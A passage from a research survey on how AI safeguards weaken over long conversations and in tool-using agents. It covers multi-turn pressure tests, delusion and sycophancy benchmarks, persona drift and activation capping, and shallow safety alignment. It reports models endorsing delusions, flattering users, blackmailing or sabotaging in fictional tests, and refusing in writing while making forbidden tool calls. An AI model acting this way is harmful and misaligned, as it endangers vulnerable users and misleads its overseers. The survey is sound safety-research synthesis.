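| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each decline had happened by the sixth reply. Developers could therefore discover this problem without running a 100-message test, but they would miss nearly all of it if they tested only a single message.

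The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply. The later percentages therefore include many conversations in which the model had already given in, and they show how often it was behaving unsafely at that depth, not how often it failed for the first time. (How small risks per turn add up over a conversation is a separate calculation.)

Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages to check whether the user had simply become more aggressive. After about depth 30 to 40, it labelled around half or more of those messages safe, but the share of safe replies kept falling. This suggests that replies depend on the earlier exchange as well as the latest message, although a message that looks harmless by itself can still serve a harmful aim.

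Two requests are far too few to estimate how common the decline is across harmful requests. The models are small compared with the leading commercial systems, which also have filters and monitoring. One classifier assigned all the labels, and reasonable people could draw the line between safe and unsafe medical advice differently. Salmani and Lewis say they have not shown that length alone causes the decline, since repetition, accumulated messages and earlier concessions all increased together.

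Comparing their results with DelusionEval makes that last caveat look important. Under deliberate pressure, the share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points within six replies, while GPT-5.4 dropped about 11 points over 350 added messages of ordinary, if troubled, conversation. The comparison is rough because the models and behaviours differ. But Kalinich and colleagues found something similar within a single experiment. The content of the preceding conversation explained the loss of accuracy, while length alone did not, and accuracy fell most after adversarial material. A general rule about when safeguards weaken should therefore probably not be based on message count alone.

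### What has improved

OpenAI reported its first results on the problem two months after admitting it. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a set of difficult long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on this set. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor in long conversations involving requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, and its safety held up better as the conversations went on.

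OpenAI chose these cases for their difficulty, so the failure rate of just under 5% is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. The number of people affected could still be large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so that would be 750,000 people a week.

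In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, but since no rate can exceed 100%, the earlier model must have responded safely in at most two-thirds of the suicide and self-harm cases.

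That result is compatible with 95% reliability seven months earlier because the tests contained different kinds of request. The October conversations contained requests for dangerous instructions. The May conversations tested whether the model recognised that earlier messages had changed the meaning of a later request, which might look ordinary by itself. A model can be good at refusing requests for dangerous instructions and still often miss requests whose meaning depends on earlier messages.

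The May update also addressed warning signs spread over several chats. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier safety-relevant context, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time if a serious concern comes up. In tests with multiple conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI ran these tests on its own safeguards and again did not give starting rates.

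DelusionEval is an outside check, though OpenAI and Google helped fund it and the judge is an OpenAI model. The table shows how often five models displayed some of the behaviours in stretches of up to 20 messages. A developer would want more of the behaviours in the last two rows.

| Behaviour in the reply | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
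| Endorses a delusion | 36.7% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| Misrepresents itself as sentient | 45.4% | 13.9% | 27.3% | 50.2% | 66.2% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 50.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 71.9% |
| Discourages self-harm | 30.0% | 70.0% | 47.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| Discourages violence | 7.2% | 51.0% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5.4's safeguards still weaken as conversations get longer, but this effect is much smaller than the safety improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Even with 350 added messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, whereas GPT-4o failed 70% of the time with no added messages.

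In some tests, the safer models become more careful as a conversation goes on. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models the history of a simulated conversation with a user whose delusions gradually worsened. 404 Media reports that the models with higher safety scores became more cautious with the user as the chat went on. These were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. GPT-4o, the subject of several wrongful-death lawsuits, did badly, as did Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro.

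This doesn't contradict the other studies. When a user's condition gets worse, a longer conversation also contains more evidence that something is wrong, and a model that uses that evidence should become more cautious. In the experiment by Kalinich and colleagues, by contrast, the surrounding conversation was only irrelevant text.

### Why progress is uneven

Developers improve most on the behaviours they define and measure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on 13 categories of disallowed content. In the two new categories, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% for mental health. In categories OpenAI already tested, the share rose from 81% to 89% for self-harm instructions and stayed at about 93% for extremism. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between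 new and old categories, because OpenAI built the tests around cases where its existing models did badly, and the two new categories had the most room to improve.

GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern on DelusionEval. It almost never endorsed a delusion outright, but 41% of its replies in the relevant conversations contained mystical or science-fiction themes of awakening and consciousness, and 62% praised or affirmed the user. It was more likely than GPT-4o to give a flattering or validating summary of what the user had written (30% against 22%). Such replies are often harmless, so a developer can't simply train a model to avoid them, but they appeared alongside delusions throughout the chat logs.

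A dangerous request can also look like an ordinary task. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations with users in crisis. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of these conversations, and that current chatbots almost never explicitly encourage suicide. But Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about the user's own death, sometimes in the same reply that urged the user to seek support. The written reasoning of one Qwen model shows how this can happen. Moore and colleagues found that the model often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing.

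A model can also recognise a crisis without giving a protective reply. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 user messages, one a day, from a fictional man developing psychosis. Human raters judged when each model began to treat the conversation as a mental-health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22, while four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant began to on day 7, but neither it nor GPT-5.1 Thinking ever advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. The three Claude 4.5 models gave that advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days.

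Each model was tested in only one conversation, so the exact days could easily change on a second run. The contrast between comforting the user and telling them to step away looks more like a difference in design, and developers who aim for different responses will get different results on any single test. Sterna and colleagues consider both extremes potentially harmful, and describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature medicalisation and disengagement. Clinicians don't fully agree on the right response either, and the experts who rated replies for OpenAI in October 2025 reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

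A bigger or newer model does not reliably fix the problem. On DelusionEval, Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user in 27% of replies, compared with 14% for the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on delusions than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The small Qwen3.5-9B would rank among the safest models if judged only on bad behaviours, with the lowest sycophancy of any model tested (10%), but it discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies where that was called for.

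IBTimes UK quotes Nicholls as arguing that the gap between laboratories points to "specific engineering and alignment choices" rather than a flaw in the technology. That seems right for the worst failures, since some models avoid them in conversations where others don't. It explains the decline in safeguards less convincingly, because Kalinich and colleagues found that decline in every model family they tested.

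## What makes a model's behaviour change as a conversation grows?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why safeguards weaken in long conversations. Developers may do most of their safety training on short exchanges, which would leave models unprepared for long ones. Instructions at the start of the context may lose influence as more text follows them. The model may continue patterns in its own earlier replies. The user and the model may reinforce each other and gradually become more extreme. The model may also move away from its trained assistant character, which is called persona drift. Several of these can happen in the same conversation.

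Some of the evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change one factor, hold the others fixed and see whether the model behaves differently. The remaining evidence comes from correlations or arguments.

| Possible cause | Best evidence so far | Outcome studied |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training on short exchanges | Mostly argument | None directly |
| Early instructions losing influence | Intervention, on small models | Instruction-following |
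| Continuing its own earlier patterns | Intervention, including on commercial models | Task performance |
| Mutual reinforcement | Intervention between two models, case studies with simulated users | Style and content of debates |
| Persona drift | Intervention, on mid-sized open models | Harmful replies to role-play prompts, a few long conversations |

None of these intervention studies measured how often safeguards fail in long conversations with real users, so applying their results to the failures in the previous section takes some inference.

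### Training on short exchanges

Salmani and Lewis argue that developers mostly train models on single harmful prompts and judge each reply in isolation. If so, a request that arrives after fifty messages is unlike most of the examples used in safety training. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it because it used models that were already trained. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same harmful requests, one in short conversations and the other in long ones, and then compare them. OpenAI's results on long conversations improved after the company worked on them, but other changes could explain that, such as the notes that a separate model now writes about earlier warning signs.

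### Early instructions losing influence

A system prompt stays in the context throughout a conversation, but it makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If all tokens got equal weight, a 100-token system prompt would receive 10% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 10,000.

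Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how fast a prompt's influence fades. The experiment added the same human-written text after two prompts that differed, for example, in one word or in language, then compared the model's internal state at each point in that text. Because the added text was identical, any remaining difference must have come from the prompt. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. Each tenfold increase in t therefore reduced the difference to between 20% and 28% of its previous size. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained networks with the same design, where α was between about 0.2 and 0.5.

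Xiang then gave the prompt extra attention, which stopped or even reversed the fading. A mild version of this intervention made models follow instructions better, but it also slightly worsened their text prediction and made them echo the instructions in their replies. In conversations of several turns, the improvement was only a consistent trend. The models were small and open, and one had 160 million parameters. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a more practical approach that keeps standing instructions in a dedicated section at the start of the context, and reports that models followed them better in long chats.

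Fading can explain why a model stops obeying a system prompt, like the one OpenAI edited to reduce GPT-4o's flattery. It explains less about refusals learned in training, because the model stores those in its parameters, where they don't compete for attention in the same way. In a real conversation, instructions can also survive because the first replies follow them and later replies can imitate the first ones. Xiang's design deliberately prevents this imitation.

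### Continuing its own earlier patterns

This imitation could preserve bad behaviour as well as good. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of related questions and checked whether a behaviour in one reply predicted the same behaviour in the next. On one set of risky requests, three open models refused 90% of the time if they had refused the previous request and 33% of the time if they hadn't. Sycophancy persisted less strongly, and factual errors least. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed broadly similar patterns.

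These figures probably overstate the effect of conversation history. The researchers placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one request about weapons would probably refuse the next one even in a fresh chat. The carry-over largely disappeared when they shuffled the topics. They interpret this as a sign that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation, but shuffling would also remove a pattern that came only from grouping similar questions.

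Editing the model's earlier replies is a better test. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as coding and mathematics, in which the user reveals the requirements bit by bit. Five models scored 0.14 to 0.22 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they got the whole task at once. When the researchers replayed the same user messages but replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", scores rose by 0.027 on average, about a seventh of the loss.

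Replacing the model's earlier replies with one word raised scores by 0.069 in a subset of 264 conversations. Repeating the word to match the original length raised them by 0.068, so the shorter context doesn't explain the gain. The effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.13 on coding, where the model presumably needed its previous work. In tasks marked either right or wrong, the replacement turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures.

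Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of those conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. The replies that mattered weren't especially close to the end, so deleting the oldest or newest messages wouldn't reliably help.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that models often answered about as well when one-sentence summaries replaced all their earlier replies. In one real conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of analysing data, then later asked the model to switch to another. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. Without its previous reply in the context, it wrote correct code.

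All this evidence concerns the quality of answers. The same mechanism could plausibly weaken refusals, because once a model has partly complied, its context contains an example of its own compliance. This is unlikely to be the only cause, since Moore and colleagues found in DelusionEval that conversation length still had an effect after they controlled for the behaviour in earlier replies.

### The Assistant Axis

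A base model can imitate many characters, and post-training teaches it to play one, the helpful assistant. Persona drift is movement away from that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and measured how far each strayed from it.

The researchers started with 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and prophet. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then recorded the role-playing model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text, at a middle layer. They averaged these over all the tokens in the replies that fully played the role to get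 one role vector, and did the same for the replies that partly played it to get another. They dropped either category if it had fewer than ten replies.

They also collected replies to the same questions from the model acting normally. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of these ordinary replies minus the average of the vectors for full role-playing:

v = mean(default Assistant) − mean(fully played roles).

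A reply's projection, its position on the axis, shows how Assistant-like its activations are. The axis closely matches the direction along which the role vectors differ most, which the researchers found separately using principal component analysis. In all three models, roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the Assistant end, while ghost and bard lie far from it.

The researchers also changed models' behaviour by pushing their activations along the axis. They told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when they pushed it away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing base models toward the Assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as helpful professionals, so post-training seems to build partly on characters already present in the base model.

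To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. Whichever model played the user, all three tested models stayed close to the Assistant end in coding and writing conversations. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious. Practical questions and requests for well-defined tasks tended to keep a model near the Assistant end. Models tended to drift when users disclosed something painful, pressed them to reflect on their own nature, or asked them to write in a particular author's voice.

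### Does drift make a model more harmful?

A model can drift without becoming dangerous, so Lu and colleagues tested whether drift is linked to harmful replies. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges. In separate runs, they followed each exchange with one of 440 harmful questions and recorded how often the model gave a harmful reply. Harmful replies were more common when the opening reply was further from the Assistant end (r = 0.39 to 0.52).

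A correlation of that size means position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. The particular role matters too. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. The researchers conclude that drift makes it possible for a model to take on harmful traits, which fits the data better than the claim that drift itself is harmful. These conversations had only two turns and began with an instruction to play a role, so the correlation doesn't show how much harm gradual drift causes over a long chat.

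The researchers then tested an intervention, activation capping, which stops activations from moving too far from the Assistant end. At each chosen layer it applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If τ is 10 and the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which moves the position up to 10 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

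Lu and colleagues set τ at roughly the average position of ordinary Assistant replies and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful replies, capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

That is a large effect, but the three models originally gave harmful replies to persona prompts 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller.

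The researchers also tested capping on a few long conversations by replaying the same user messages. In one, a simulated user in distress gradually withdrew from other people, and Llama endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the user's messages as signs of serious distress. In another, the user's family was worried about them, but Qwen told the user that they were "touching the edges of something real". Capping made Qwen's response more measured. These replays are the most direct evidence that keeping a model in character can prevent failures late in a conversation, but there are too few to estimate how often it would work.

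Other researchers have been cautious about treating the axis as a definitive measure of a model's character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only as a measuring scale. Artificially strengthening or weakening some internal features linked to storytelling moved models along that scale in the expected direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracts the axis in many languages and finds that it differs between them, so a cap that works in English might need adjusting for other languages. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single straight line probably misses part of the persona, and that they tested no leading commercial systems.

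### The latest message or the whole history?

One result from Lu and colleagues seems to count against the idea that drift builds up. They predicted where the model's next reply would fall on the axis from numerical summaries of the meaning of about 15,000 user messages. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that position depends most strongly on the latest message, rather than on where the model was before.

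Conversation history can change a model's reply even when the latest message stays the same. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with simulated users who revealed personal matters. Some conversations became gradually more intimate, while others stayed at one level of intimacy. They then added matched final messages to the different histories and compared the replies on 26 measures of behaviour. After correction for multiple testing, 119 of 832 comparisons (14%) showed a difference. Differences appeared most often in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of their situation (18 of 32 comparisons).

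The effects also lasted after the conversation moved on. In another test, the user revealed something deeply personal and then made small talk for four turns. Of 38 differences present at the start of the small talk, 30 were still detectable at the end, though the typical effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size. After a user mentioned panic attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol was still suggesting ways to cope with an attack several messages later, when the user only needed to find a document for a project. Some users would find that considerate and others intrusive.

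These results conflict less than they first appear to. Lu and colleagues point out that a user's latest message depends partly on the conversation so far. Someone who has spent ten turns talking about grief will write a different eleventh message from someone who has been fixing a spreadsheet. So when the latest message predicts the model's position, some of its predictive power comes from the earlier conversation.

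The 10% figure is also weaker evidence against an effect of conversation history than it looks. The change in position is the new position minus the old one, and the latest message contains little information about the old one. The latest message could therefore predict the change badly even if it completely determined the model's position at every turn. The figure does count against a simple account in which each kind of message moves the model a fixed distance from its previous position, because messages would then predict changes well.

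The studies also measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured one broad property of a reply and left 23% to 47% of its variation unexplained, some of which could be due to earlier messages. Kwok and colleagues measured many specific behaviours, and most of their comparisons showed no detectable difference. These results are consistent with the latest message largely setting the character of the reply, while earlier messages affect how the model interprets it. A good test would put the same harmful request after different conversation histories and measure both the model's position on the axis and the harmfulness of its reply.

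### Drift in long coding sessions

Coding conversations caused little drift in the Assistant Axis study, but they had at most 15 turns. An agent, a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, can work on code for hours. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, first released in May 2026) is a benchmark that studied such sessions using 57 recordings donated by users of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI.

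The researchers copy the context at some point in a session, ask the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discard the copy so the question can't affect the rest of the session. The main questions are about the model itself, such as whether it has a favourite programming language. A judge model scores each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The researchers then ask the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and structure as the session. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

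They tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.30 points for 17 of the models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 positions in the session, it ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Drift usually appeared in the earliest measurements and didn't grow steadily after that.

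When a session gets too long, coding agents replace the older part of the context with a summary, a step called compaction. If the amount of text caused drift, compaction should reduce it. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03 points, within the margin the researchers had chosen in advance as equivalent to no change.

A single reminder of about 78 tokens had a much bigger effect. It described the model as an AI assistant without preferences and included a short example of the desired format. The researchers compared it with other insertions in ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.

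| Text inserted before the question | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchanges with the same structure (three versions) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The reminder still worked about 100 model messages later, whereas the effect of restating the session's goal faded. Part of the benefit came from the interruption itself, since even unrelated exchanges raised the score. The rest is less impressive because the reminder practically contains the answer. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally decline to name the most beautiful kind of code. The result doesn't show whether a similar reminder would restore a safety refusal.

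The size of the drift is also uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges from different model families disagreed even about its direction. All 23 models in the main comparison read a transcript written by Claude, so for most of them the test measured whether they picked up another model's manner. A later extension found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

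Naming a favourite language is harmless, but some models also became worse at following instructions. After reading the real session, four Anthropic models were 18 to 53 percentage points less likely to give a single command with no introduction or formatting when asked to. But the real session helped them when they continued the same coding task with tools, probably because it contained file names and error messages they needed.

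Ding et al. and Lu et al. may both be right about coding. A model can stay in character while it fixes bugs and still answer differently when someone suddenly asks about its feelings. Similar questions caused drift in the shorter conversations.

### When each side reinforces the other

So far the user's messages have mostly been fixed or scripted. In a real conversation, the model's reply also changes what the user writes next. A lonely user might confide more after a warm reply, and the model might then reply more warmly still, until they reach a point that neither would have reached alone. The chat logs of people with delusions fit this pattern, as do some of the simulated conversations in the Assistant Axis study. Replaying fixed user messages can't test the idea, because those messages don't change in response to the model's replies.

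Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. Ko and Geiping (2026) report in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that over 90% of the conversations ended this way. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's positive tone. Researchers call such an end point an attractor state, a mathematical term for a state that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points.

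Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies began similar to those of other models and gradually became more distinctive. Repeated runs ended similarly, and the pattern remained when the researchers stopped assigning the models opposing sides.

The paper also cites a separation score above 1 for every model as evidence that the end points are distinct. The repeated runs are better evidence, because the score can't fall below 1. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by one model's own spread, and that distance already includes the spread.

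Experimentally changing a model's partner changed where the debates ended. Models tended to move toward their partner's usual end point, some more than others. Claude Haiku changed little and drew other models toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This shows that two speakers can shape each other's behaviour over many turns, though the study measured style and opinions rather than harm. The results also may not carry over to people, who can close the chat, sleep on it or ask a friend. To find out how strongly people and models influence each other, researchers would have to assign people at random to models that respond differently and track both sides of the conversation.

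## Why does safety training fail to carry over to new conditions?

A model can drift away from the conditions it was trained for during a long conversation, or it can start outside them. Suppose a hospital's chatbot refuses to give a stranger a patient's records. The hospital then connects the same model to its database as an agent, a stranger makes the same request, and the model looks up and exports the records. The model hasn't changed, but it learned to refuse by writing a sentence, and now it has to choose a database command.

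This is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the conditions in which a model is trained or tested and those in which it is used. It can make even a large, accurate test misleading. Say a model fails on 0.1% of chat requests and 30% of agent tasks. If one test in 1,000 is an agent task, the measured failure rate is about 0.13%. If agent tasks make up a fifth of real use, the actual rate is about 6%. Running ten times as many tests in the same proportions would only measure the 0.13% more precisely.

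### Many rules fit the same examples

Developers mostly train a model on examples of good behaviour, and many different rules can fit the same examples. A thousand English chats in which the assistant refuses to help poison someone fit the rule "don't help people hurt others", but they also fit "refuse when certain English words appear" and "apologise when a user asks this kind of question". Models don't store rules as sentences, but their behaviour can match one rule better than another. These rules lead to the same behaviour on every training example but different behaviour when a user writes in Swahili or the model has a tool to call. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also follow a rule that applies only during tests.

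Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In fictional tests that gave them a goal and an unethical way to reach it, the models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

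In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist anything itself. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from the test-like examples, which had taken 28 times as much text, and produced a model that did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The likely explanation is that examples with reasons rule out some of the narrower rules a model could learn from actions alone. The experiment doesn't show which rule the model had followed before, but Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on playing the character of Claude.

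Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in the original test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes concerning behaviour that researchers found by exploring a wider range of new simulated deployments.

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and some requests make these goals conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and subjects than safety training does, so a model may be able to do a task in a form that its safety training didn't cover.

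Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation need different remedies. GPT-4o's sycophancy looks like a case of competing objectives, since the goal of user approval conflicted with honest advice, and more examples in more languages would not have resolved that conflict. Mismatched generalisation does call for broader training, and it can get worse as models improve, because safety training may not cover each new ability. Kutasov and colleagues make a similar point about the rapidly growing variety of tasks that developers use to train capabilities. They found that just adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training improved behaviour in the agent tests faster.

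### Safety training in the first few words

Safety training can also have little effect beyond the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models and found that their replies to harmful requests differed mostly in the first few tokens. After that, the trained models continued much as the base models would have. This works well when the reply opens with a refusal, because even a base model will usually continue one, but it gives little protection when the reply opens in some other way.

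Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, try to explain why this happens. Language models learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly they predict each token of an example:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t of the reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters according to the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens produce a stronger gradient for two reasons. An early token affects the prediction of every later token, so the parameters that produce it receive a signal from many terms of the sum, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. Late tokens also depend on more preceding text, which spreads their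 signal more thinly.

Measurements fit this account. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the trained and base models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. Extra training aimed at tokens that the base model still favoured made several small models considerably harder to manipulate.

A simpler explanation fits equally well. If a base model already continues a refusal correctly once it has begun, its loss on the later tokens is small, and so is the gradient. Later positions would then learn little, whether or not the signal weakens on its way through the network. Developers need to strengthen the signal at later positions if it is too weak, but if the examples are too easy, they need ones in which a reply starts badly and then recovers. All of this evidence comes from models with up to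 8 billion parameters.

### From chat to action

Refusals learned in chat don't always carry over to agents. One reason may be that an agent often starts its reply with a tool call (a structured command to another program), which leaves no natural place for the apology that would open a refusal in chat. None of the studies of agents tested this directly.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap between what five open models refuse in chat and what they do with tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools. Fixed rules checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data. Under ordinary prompting, between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Qwen3-14B had the largest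 gap even though it refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, nearly the highest rate of the five.

Some of this gap may come from the wording, since the tool versions named the tools to use and the chat versions did not. Chance probably contributes too. The comparison starts from requests that a model refused in one chat run, and as Larsen's experiment showed, a model that refuses once may comply on the next try. A second chat run on the same requests would have shown how much of the gap was due to chance.

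The researchers also looked in the models' activations for a refusal signal, a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. So a weakened refusal signal seems to be part of the cause, but strengthening it is a crude remedy because it worked mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all.

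Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of early 2026 in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company and a law firm. Most of the harmful requests included an attempt to manipulate the model. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden tool calls under three versions of the system prompt.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Added safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
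|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Claude led mostly because it rarely used tools. Under neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, so it could not have made a forbidden one in those runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. These rates are low partly because, in most of the workplaces, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden.

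In 219 runs with the safety reminder in place, about 5% of such runs, the model refused in writing but made the forbidden call anyway. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that safety in text does not transfer to actions. However, they judged the written reply only after the tool calls had finished. In 167 of the 219 cases the model made a single forbidden call, so it could have opened a file, detected that the request was improper and then declined to go further. That would still be a privacy breach in a real hospital, but it is a different fault from announcing a refusal while carrying out the request.

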